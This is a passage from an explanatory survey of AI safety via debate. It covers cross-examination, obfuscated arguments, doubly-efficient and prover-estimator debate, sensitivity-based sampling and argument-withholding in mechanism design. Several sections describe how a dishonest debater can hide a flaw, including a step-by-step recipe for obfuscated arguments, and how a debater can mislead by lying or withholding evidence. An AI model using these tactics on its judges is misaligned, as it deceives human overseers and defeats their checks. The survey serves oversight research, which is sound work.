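Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can check a huge calculation by repeatedly halving it. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. Bob asks how many are below 500,000, and Alice correctly says 41,538. That commits her to 36,961 primes in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob challenges that half. Alice must then split it again. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice shifts the error to the lower half at any point, Bob challenges that half instead.

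Here the length of the debate grows with the number of splits rather than the number of cases. Irving and colleagues argue that the same holds for many long arguments, which are long because they cover many branches. One debater can state the conclusion of each branch, and the other can choose which branch to examine.

They describe these results as analogies, because the results assume a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the guarantee can fail for debaters with limited computing power, because one side may make a flawed argument that the other cannot efficiently refute.

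*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that a model in training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. Earlier theory assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in practice they have to learn this from its verdicts. An opponent might know about the second crash but not mention it because it has not yet learned that such evidence persuades the judge.

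Lechner and colleagues model debaters who face a series of questions and see the judge's verdict on each debate but never the correct answer. They construct cases in which adversarial debaters never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate make only a constant number of mistakes. They also show that, for any constant d above 1, there are problems where the best learning method makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but where k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong answers cause little more than k mistakes in the long run.

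### When the debate ends too soon

A length limit can produce the wrong verdict even if both debaters are perfect. Suppose E exists and the opponent knows it, but the rules allow only three statements, counting C itself. The debate then ends after D, and the judge wrongly accepts C. As in the first row of the table of probabilities, the opponent's silence about E is no evidence that E doesn't exist, because the opponent never had a turn to raise it.

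The resignation rule avoids this problem as long as the debate can continue until one side gives up. For debates that have to stop earlier, Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether the judge's opinion has settled. The developers can ask for a verdict after each statement, and if it still changes every time near the end, the debate isn't working. In the running example, C goes from in to out to in, so this check would give a warning after D. The check can miss a problem if the last few statements happen not to change the verdict.

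They also want the judge to reward debaters for admitting ignorance, if they can justify it. Imagine a debate over who wins a certain board game, with a limit of 100 moves. Alice says the game is too long to settle within the limit. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the limit was long enough; otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play.

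In the three-statement debate about the program, for example, the opponent says that three statements are too few to decide whether the program is safe, then attacks with B. If the proponent can show that the bug has been fixed, it answers with N, the judge confirms the repair, and the opponent loses. If the proponent's best answer is D, the debate reaches the limit with D still open to challenge, and the opponent's claim of ignorance succeeds.

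To apply this rule, the judge has to recognize when a line is finished. In a board game, the rules determine this. In the dispute over the program, the judge must recognize that N needs no further discussion but D does.

Debaters may learn to plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice if this happened so often that debate became useless. The opposite failure, where a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent could not show this, is harder to notice.

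### How little of the debate the judge has to read

A debate can be much longer than the judge has time to read, because the judge may need to read only part of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict under optimal play. The count includes the bits the judge reads from both the question and the transcript.

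Suppose a circuit can answer the question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple operation such as "and" or "or" from at most two inputs. The debaters can argue about the circuit's output by walking backward through it. At each gate, one debater points to the input that supports its side, and the walk continues there until it reaches a bit of the question. The judge reads this single line of argument in full. Its length in bits is at most the circuit's depth (the length of the longest path through it) plus one.

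*Cross-examination* needs far fewer bits for deep circuits:

1. Alice, who claims that the answer is no, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if Alice has written "yes" there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob chose, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the value is wrong, or if Alice's own final value is "yes", Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

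If the correct answer is no, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob has no mistake to point to. If it is yes, Alice has to either make a mistake somewhere or write "yes" at the end, and Bob can point to whichever she does. This is a larger version of the debate about three listed facts, in which one side commits to a complete account and the other has to find a single error in it.

For a circuit with s gates, the number of the chosen gate takes log₂(s) bits and the three values take one bit each, for a total of log₂(s) + 3. A circuit with 2²⁰ gates, just over a million, therefore needs at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If that circuit had a depth of 1,000, walking through it could take 1,001 bits.

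The same method can check a verdict on an argument graph. For a graph with 100 arguments, the input is 10,000 bits, one for each possible attack. A circuit that builds the grounded extension needs about four gates per possible attack in each round, and 100 rounds are always enough. The circuit therefore has about four million gates, just under 2²², so the judge has to read at most 25 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer can depend on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, which is 14 here.

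So cross-examination lets the judge be sure of C's label on a graph of 100 arguments after reading 25 bits, but only if the graph is already on record. If E is on record and Alice ignores it, Bob can point to the gate where she does so. But Bob has nothing to challenge if E is missing, because Alice's calculation is then correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to everything that debate can decide. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes down each step of evaluating the transcript, in place of the judge, and Bob challenges one step. If the evaluation takes a polynomial number of steps, the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to log n. Such debates can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short piece of advice to the judge that depends only on the length of the question. Letting the judge choose at random which bits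 to read would save very little. For questions that depend on all their bits, such a judge must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits to err less than a third of the time.

The bounds assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need it to cross-examine a circuit with a million gates, since he can recompute every gate on an ordinary computer. But finding the best move in the ordinary debate that comes first may take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or did not know how the judge worked.

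Reading a bit is also much simpler than making a human judgment. In the formal model, the judge reads a few values and applies a known rule without error. A person deciding whether a faulty test machine explains a crash may spend an hour on one step and still get it wrong.

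## When neither debater can find the flawed step

A judge can learn from an opponent's silence only if an opponent who knew a claim was false could also point to the mistake, and often nobody can. For example, a programmer who sees a long program give the wrong answer knows it contains a bug, but may need days to find the faulty line.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can exploit *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and a flawed step somewhere, and although both debaters may know this, neither can efficiently find the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to this problem as one of the things debate needs to reward the right behavior in training.

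### Debates about icebergs and trains

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who could reason well but knew little physics. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test and got at least one easier physics problem wrong. The debaters broke each question into smaller ones and continued with one of those until they reached a question the judge could settle.

New rules stopped some of the simpler tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. One version of the rules therefore let the other side question a teammate of that debater who had read the debate only up to that statement.

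No rule stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics problem they studied, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to look at every step.

Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two of them had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written down. At the smallest steps, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on those steps.

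Suppose a conclusion needs all of 99 subclaims and one of them is false. If Bob, who disputes the conclusion, picks a subclaim at random, he has a 1 in 99 chance of picking the false one. A judge who started with even odds that there was a flaw, and who sees one random subclaim pass the check, should still put the chance of a flaw at 49.7%. The judge learns almost nothing from Bob's failure to find a flaw, even if Bob is honest, skilled and eager to win.

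Bob can also give his own reasons for thinking that the conclusion is false, but Alice can then make the same complaint about his argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is hard to factor. Bob correctly says that it is not prime, runs a fast test for primes, and gives a proof that the test works. Alice says that the number is prime, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of her claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Alice replies that Bob's proof must also contain a mistake, and that she can't find it either.

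In the debate about the number of primes below a million, Bob could count the primes in each half, so he always knew which half to challenge. Here he has no such method. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

### How to hide a flaw

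In formal logic, there is a simple recipe for an obfuscated argument. Suppose that Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

- A.
- If A, then F.

Together they imply F, so at least one is false. If A is true, only the second is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic.

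To defend an uncertain statement A, Alice can pick another uncertain statement B and assert "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Alice can then defend each of these two statements in the same way. Each round doubles the number of statements, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, of which at most one is false.

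Alice looks for subclaims that are probably true if her answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough rounds, either the subclaim she is defending happens to be true, or she has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily use them to defend a false claim.

Many honest arguments are long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts every argument of this form will distrust honest ones too. Asking whether the argument matches the debater's own reasons doesn't help either, because an expert may know the answer from experience and still have to build a long argument for a judge who lacks that experience.

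One reader suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could justify their suspicions. An expert who has worked through many physics problems may only be able to say that this approach feels messy.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which Alice must write out her whole argument without leaving any step for later. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol works like the cross-examination of a circuit, except that it has steps small enough for a person to judge instead of gates.

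Bob can now find a false step by checking each one, because the protocol assumes he can predict how a person would judge it. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is.

People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study as flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

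This version works best when the conclusion doesn't depend too strongly on the exact probabilities. If changing each probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ, the number of ratings grows with K². For a conclusion that needs 99 nearly certain answers, K is about 99 and K² is 9,801. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. Even with K = 1, the formula in the protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a version the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

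The main drawback of either version is the length of the text. When a reader of *Debate update* proposed that debaters write out their arguments in full, Barnes answered that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In complexity terms, debate then decides the questions in MA, a version of NP with a randomized checker, instead of those in PSPACE.

This matters because a model may know shortcuts that people don't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument a person can judge may take far more steps than the model needs. If the model needs a million steps and the version a person can judge takes the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion.

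If Alice writes only the short version of her argument and expands just the step that Bob challenges, she may be able to hide a flaw among steps that Bob cannot check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob give Alice similar problems in which he has planted the answers. If she can't solve them, she probably can't solve the ones in her argument either. This works for some kinds of problem but not others.

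### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, because he may not know where the flaw is. The first version appeared in June 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) gives a corrected version.

Alice first answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw with Bob's probability. Each round then goes as follows:

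1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into a verdict on the current claim.
4. Alice gains if this verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite.
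5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on it.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Consider again a conclusion that needs 99 subclaims, one of which is false, and suppose that a person can judge each subclaim directly. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his view that the conclusion is false, and gives each subclaim a 98/99 probability of being true. Alice picks one and says that its probability is too low. In 98 cases out of 99 the subclaim is true and she gains 1/99. In the remaining case she loses 98/99. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob doesn't know which subclaim is false.

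If Alice knew where the flaw was, she could avoid it and gain an advantage, so the protocol assumes that Bob has access to the same abilities as Alice. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and Irving, summarizes the first version. In the discussion below it, Irving says that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger model than Bob or a very different one.

Now suppose that all 99 subclaims are true and Bob lies by giving the same probabilities. Alice gains only 1/99 each time, so honesty has a slight advantage, because Bob can deny a true conclusion while being almost right about every subclaim.

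Bob has a harder time denying a conclusion that needs only a majority. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, he can deny that a majority do only by saying that at least 17 of those 66 don't. He must then give the 66 an average chance of being wrong of at least about 26%, so Alice can pick one of them and gain about 0.26 or more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors combine. ρ is 99 for the conclusion that needs all 99 subclaims and about 4 for the majority.

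The June 2025 version defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. That definition used the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, whereas the corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two can differ widely. If exactly one of 99 subclaims is false, each has an overall 1/99 chance of being false, but the last is certain to be false once the first 98 turn out true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

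Under the corrected theorem, an honest Alice has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d levels if she has a ρ-stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim. If she answers wrongly, Bob can keep her expected reward close to zero, whether or not her decomposition is stable. An honest Alice can therefore lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help her defend a wrong answer.

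These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the protocol can still get individual questions wrong. They also assume that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the bound is useful only if Alice makes few subclaims at a time.

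The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy, because it constructs the strategy using the correct answers, which nobody has in a real debate. Training has to discover the strategy instead. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such training with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. Neither side clearly learned. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% and the prover's reward was mostly negative.

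Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, rather than the size of the models. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations. The models were small, and the subclaims they produced often had little to do with the original question. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Sampling the steps that matter

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 does not ask Bob for probabilities. He can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile:

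1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule fixed in advance, such as "most of them must be true", has to turn her answers into the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues on that subclaim.
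4. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so if Bob picks a paper at random from those she says support the claim, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her.

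If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The table shows the cases in between, for 99 papers. The last column gives the cube of the sensitivity, which matters when the debate has three levels of this kind.

| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Over three levels |
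|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

For a majority vote, the sensitivity is the number of papers said to support the claim, divided by the number of lies needed. For other rules, Bob needs a more general measure, *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight.

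With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion needs all 99 subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 99.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so her wrong answers form a sensitive block. That block has weight at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

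The same argument applies at every level, so Bob catches a lie at the top with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, this bound is 1/4³ = 1/64. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at each step, has 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom.

Bob catches the lie in only one debate in 64, so the debaters have to repeat the process. After 293 repetitions, there is a 99% chance that he has caught it. People judge at most 293 subclaims. Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels in every debate, or about 87,000 in total, which is still less than a tenth of the number in the full tree.

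Fractional block sensitivity and ρ-stability are the same condition, so this protocol and the corrected prover-estimator debate suit the same arguments. But this protocol's guarantee is stronger because it holds for every question, and each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does.

### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same information. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the argument tree has d levels. To be right with probability 1 − ε, a checker must look up at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ answers at the bottom of the tree. For 90% accuracy over three levels, the checker needs at least 52 answers if ρ is 4, and at least 100,000 if ρ is 50.

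The bound holds because a checker who looks up fewer answers must leave some set of answers almost unexamined, even though changing that set would reverse the conclusion. It applies even if the checker sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. Bob's lookups count too, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't escape the bound. Bob has to go through every step there, even though the judge may check only one.

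The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different and that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask the question. The black-box assumption rules out the methods behind some of the strongest results on checking computations, because those methods use the inner structure of the computation. Using them here would require someone to read human judgment like code. Li and colleagues doubt this is possible, but think a weaker relaxation of the assumption might lead to better protocols.

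Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether a judge needs a second debater. They report a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single AI system cannot convince a judge efficiently in every case when human judgment is a black box. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

But Chen and colleagues show that a judge can rely on spot checks if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. The number of checks is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that fraction. For example, with 66 supporting papers out of 99, up to 16 answers can be wrong without changing the majority, so the number of checks is roughly proportional to 99/16, or about 6. This method works without assuming that two debaters are equally able or that one of them is truthful. But it requires everyone to fix the whole computation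 at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to break down a claim as they go.

### True claims that fail the test

All these methods except doubly-efficient debate work badly for a true claim if every argument Alice can find for it is sensitive. Examples include a long proof, which one wrong step can ruin, a narrow majority, and the argument that a program is safe because each of its 99 parts works correctly. In the October 2026 protocol, Alice loses at once if she makes the argument about the program with ρ set to 4. Setting ρ to 99 would let her make it, but the debaters would then need about as many repetitions as there are subclaims at the bottom of the tree.

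Barnes raised this objection in the comments on the 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She wrote that the original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. She did not think that prover-estimator debate solved the examples in *Debate update*. Irving agreed that the new protocol should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

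Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the protocol by arguing that people should distrust an argument that combines many imprecise judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. This is a good reason for caution about legal or scientific evidence, but not about mathematics, where a proof with a thousand steps can be reliable. They suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

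Alice can sometimes replace a sensitive argument with a sturdier one. For example, she could defend a program with overlapping tests, so that her case holds even if a few of them are unreliable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, under their 2025 definition of stability. They leave open how often debaters could find such evidence in practice. The judge also has to know whether the evidence is independent.

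Some knowledge may have no suitable argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. A model with knowledge like this will lose debates about things it knows, so the judge can't treat Alice's defeat as evidence that her claim is false.

### The same fragility in argument graphs

None of these papers uses Dung's framework, but his rule for accepting a claim is sensitive. A claim is in only if all its attackers are out. If it has ten attackers, Alice needs ten subclaims of the form "this attacker is out", and a mistake in any one of them reverses the verdict, so the sensitivity is 10.

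In the earlier six-level example, the sensitivity is 1,000, the same as the number of lines in the proponent's strategy. The proponent's replies don't increase it, because the proponent needs only one working reply to each attack.

Breaking the list of attackers into smaller groups doesn't help. Eight attackers give a sensitivity of 8 in one step, or of 2 at each of three levels, which multiplies to the same 8. Giving several replies to each objection doesn't help either, because all the replies to one objection could be false, and Bob would still have to pick that objection to discover this.

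Like cross-examination, these protocols depend on a complete record. If C has an attacker that Alice has not listed, sampling from her subclaims will not reveal it. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a person can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims guarantee a correct conclusion. To verify this for a claim like "this program is safe to release", the judge would have to know every objection anyone could raise.

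## When a debater gains by leaving arguments out

An objection can be missing from the record even though somebody knows about it. Suppose the release team repeats the test itself, and the program crashes on the second machine too. Only the team now knows E, and it can keep quiet about E without telling the judge anything false.

*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) studies this problem using mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people still produce a good result. In the paper's model, each agent holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal, and all agents reveal at the same time. The judge then accepts the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. A good result is the verdict the judge would reach if every agent revealed all its arguments.

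Agents cannot invent arguments in this model. A verifier checks whether an agent could have made each argument and excludes any agent caught cheating, much as a court disregards a witness who commits perjury. But the verifier cannot check an argument that an agent never reveals, and Rahwan and Larson consider lying by hiding arguments almost impossible to detect in practice.

### A chain in which silence wins

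*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, gives an example with the same shape as the chain from E through D and B to C. In the dispute over the program, the release team holds C and E and wants the judge to accept C. A technician holds D, that the test machine was faulty, and a tester holds B, the first crash.

As before, the judge accepts C after hearing C, B and D, but not after hearing E as well. Revealing E would restore the tester's objection to the team's claim, so the team wins by withholding E. If the tester also knew about the second crash, this would not help the team, because the tester would reveal E.

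### When revealing everything is best

A set of rules is *strategy-proof* if each agent does best by being truthful, whatever the others do. In this model, being truthful means revealing every argument the agent holds. Rahwan and colleagues first give an exact condition for strategy-proofness. If an agent's claim fails when the agent reveals all its arguments, the claim must also fail when the agent hides any of them, whatever the other agents reveal. This condition nearly restates the definition, and they admit that it is difficult to apply.

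They also give an easier test, which is that revealing everything is best if none of an agent's arguments has an odd-length path to the agent's own claim. This follows from the parity rule for new arguments, since the agent can reveal such arguments one by one without ever hurting its claim.

The paths may run through other agents' arguments. For example, C and E do not attack each other, and their conflict appears only when the technician and the tester supply D and B. The condition would hold if the team held C, D and G, and an opponent whose own claim is B held B, E and F. It would fail if the team also held E. The condition therefore guarantees openness only among agents who know nothing that could hurt their own case.

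Openness can still be best when the condition fails. If the team also holds N, the unattacked argument that the bug has been fixed, then N defeats B whether or not D survives, so the team loses nothing by revealing E.

The 2008 model assumed that agents want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, as politicians might if they lose face whenever an audience rejects something they said. Under this assumption, an agent does best by revealing all its arguments if none of them has an odd path to another. Otherwise, hiding an argument can help. Suppose the team also claims that the program is ready for a large customer, and B attacks this claim too. The judge accepts both of the team's claims if it hides E, but accepts only E if the team reveals everything.

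Rahwan and Larson state that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, but their proof relies on a single graph of this shape. Without the second claim, the judge would accept one of the team's arguments whether or not the team revealed E. The team would therefore gain nothing by hiding E, even though E still has an odd path to C.

Without a verifier, agents can also put forward arguments they do not hold. For this case, Rahwan and colleagues add a second condition, that no argument outside an agent's set has a path of even length to that agent's claim. This condition also holds when the team has C, D and G and the opponent has B, E and F. But if the team could falsely put forward N, the condition fails, because N would defeat B and get C accepted.

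In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan study when agents will reveal all their arguments under the preferred semantics. The parity rule gives part of the answer because it also holds for credulous acceptance under that semantics. An agent whose arguments have no odd-length path to its claim therefore still has no reason to hide any from a credulous judge.

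### Choosing a rule that allows for omissions

In these models, the judge always applies a standard semantics. Glazer and Rubinstein instead let the listener choose the rule for deciding the debate, knowing that each debater will mention only facts that favor its own side. In their debate over five facts, of which the listener hears two, the best rule depends on who may speak and in what order.

With one speaker, the best rule divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires the speaker to present two facts from the same group. A speaker with a majority has at least three facts, so at least two of them are in the same group. The rule goes wrong only when the speaker has exactly two facts and both are in the same group, which happens in four states.

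When both debaters speak at once, one of the best rules arranges the facts in a circle, and the second debater wins by naming a fact next to the first debater's. In ten of the states, each debater has to guess what the other will say, and the listener is wrong half the time, which makes five mistakes on average.

When the second debater replies to the first, the following rule is one of the best.

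| First debater opens with | Replies that defeat it | First debater wins if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The last column lists the opening fact and every fact that could defeat it. If all of these favor the first debater, the second has no winning reply. The first debater wrongly wins if it has only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and wrongly loses if it has facts 1, 3 and 5.

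No rule for this form of debate can do better. There are only five openings, so the last column has at most five entries, which must cover all ten possible majorities of exactly three facts. An entry with three facts covers one majority, while an entry with two covers three but causes a mistake when the first debater has only those two facts.

- With no two-fact entries, at least five majorities remain uncovered.
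- With one, at least three remain uncovered, for a total of four mistakes.
- With two, at least one remains uncovered, for a total of three mistakes.
- With three or more, those entries alone cause at least three mistakes.

An entry with a single fact would cause five mistakes by itself.

The listener can learn about unmentioned facts from the second debater's choice of reply. Suppose the first debater opens with fact 1, and the second uses a winning reply if it has one and otherwise cites the lowest-numbered fact in its favor. If it replies with fact 4, the listener can infer that facts 2 and 3 favor the first debater, who must therefore have the majority. If it replies with fact 2, the chance that the first debater has the majority is only 20%.

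The outcome can therefore depend on the order in which the debaters mention two facts, as well as on the facts themselves. If the first debater opens with fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the first debater wins. The first debater also wins if the two facts are swapped. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one pair of facts like this, where neither is a good answer to the other.

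They doubt that people use rules as intricate as the one in the table, because people have to state their rules in everyday language. In one of their examples, the debaters argue whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. They asked 38 students which of four cities would best counter bad news from Bangkok, and half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the bad news came from Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

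A simple rule based on this intuition requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. With these five cities, the rule gives seven wrong verdicts. Hearing a single speaker, who must name two cities from the same group, gives only four. Hearing the other side can therefore lead to more wrong verdicts if the rule for judging replies is too crude.

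The mistakes disappear if the first debater may also concede a fact. It then has ten possible openings, five claims and five concessions, and the listener can assign a different one to each possible majority of three facts. For example, conceding fact 2 can mean "facts 1, 3 and 4 favor me", and the second debater wins by showing that one of them does not.

Rahwan and Larson object that this setting is very restricted, because it has only five arguments with no explicit relations between them. The listener also knows from the start what the five facts are about. A listener who has never heard of fact 2 can infer nothing from a debater's failure to mention it. Similarly, a judge who does not know that anyone ran a second test can infer nothing from a debater's silence about that test.

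### Deciding what to reveal turn by turn

In most disputes, the parties don't reveal everything at once, and what one says can give the other new material. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, illustrate this with a murder case. The prosecutor says that the police found the suspect's ID card near the scene, and the suspect replies that somebody stole it. The prosecutor then says that only the suspect was near the scene. The suspect claims to have been at a certain facility at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the alibi contradicts the claim that the card was stolen.

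The release team could make a similar mistake. Suppose it can support C with either an outside audit or its own test logs, and the logs also record the second crash. The team might win with the audit alone but would lose if it presented the logs too. Governatori and colleagues also give an example where a player loses by using only one of its rules but wins by using all of them, because the extra rule blocks the other side's reply. So neither saying everything nor saying as little as possible is always best.

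In their game, two players take turns. Each has private arguments, and both know the arguments already played. On its turn, a player must add arguments that restore the verdict it wants, or it loses. Neither player may take an argument back. The game passes Prakken's tests of soundness and fairness.

Governatori and colleagues regard hiding arguments as a normal part of such a dispute. They report that for every move with superfluous arguments, there is a move without them that is at least as good, so a skilled player can leave out whatever it does not need on that turn.

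This is different from playing the smallest number of arguments. One argument may defeat two of the other side's arguments but fall to a single reply, while two separate arguments would have survived that reply. A player can choose reliably between these moves only if it knows what the other side is holding back. (Control argumentation frameworks handle a similar problem by requiring a choice of arguments that works against every listed possibility.)

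### Lies, bluffs and omissions

Sakama (2012), in *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, studies debates in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. Each player has a private argumentation framework and revises it when the opponent presents a new argument, as Sakama (2013) explains in *Debate Games in Logic Programming*. Sakama also considers how a player can detect an opponent's dishonest arguments.

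In an earlier paper, *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, Sakama distinguishes lying, bullshitting and withholding information. The release team would be lying if it blamed the test machine while knowing the machine worked. It would be bullshitting if it said the bug had been fixed without knowing whether this was true. It would be withholding information if it left the technician's argument unchallenged and said nothing about the second crash.

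A lie can conflict with something else the liar says, as the suspect's story about the ID card did. Governatori and colleagues cite research in which the probability of catching a lie approaches 1 as the same players debate more often. But the team's silence about E doesn't conflict with anything on the record. The judge can infer something from that silence only if they know enough to expect the missing argument.

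Researchers disagree about whether such silence is dishonest. Some call it dishonest to use an argument while hiding another that the player knows defeats it. Governatori and colleagues find this harsh, because a player who has only part of the graph cannot know which arguments would survive on the whole of it. For example, the team may suspect that the second machine was also faulty.

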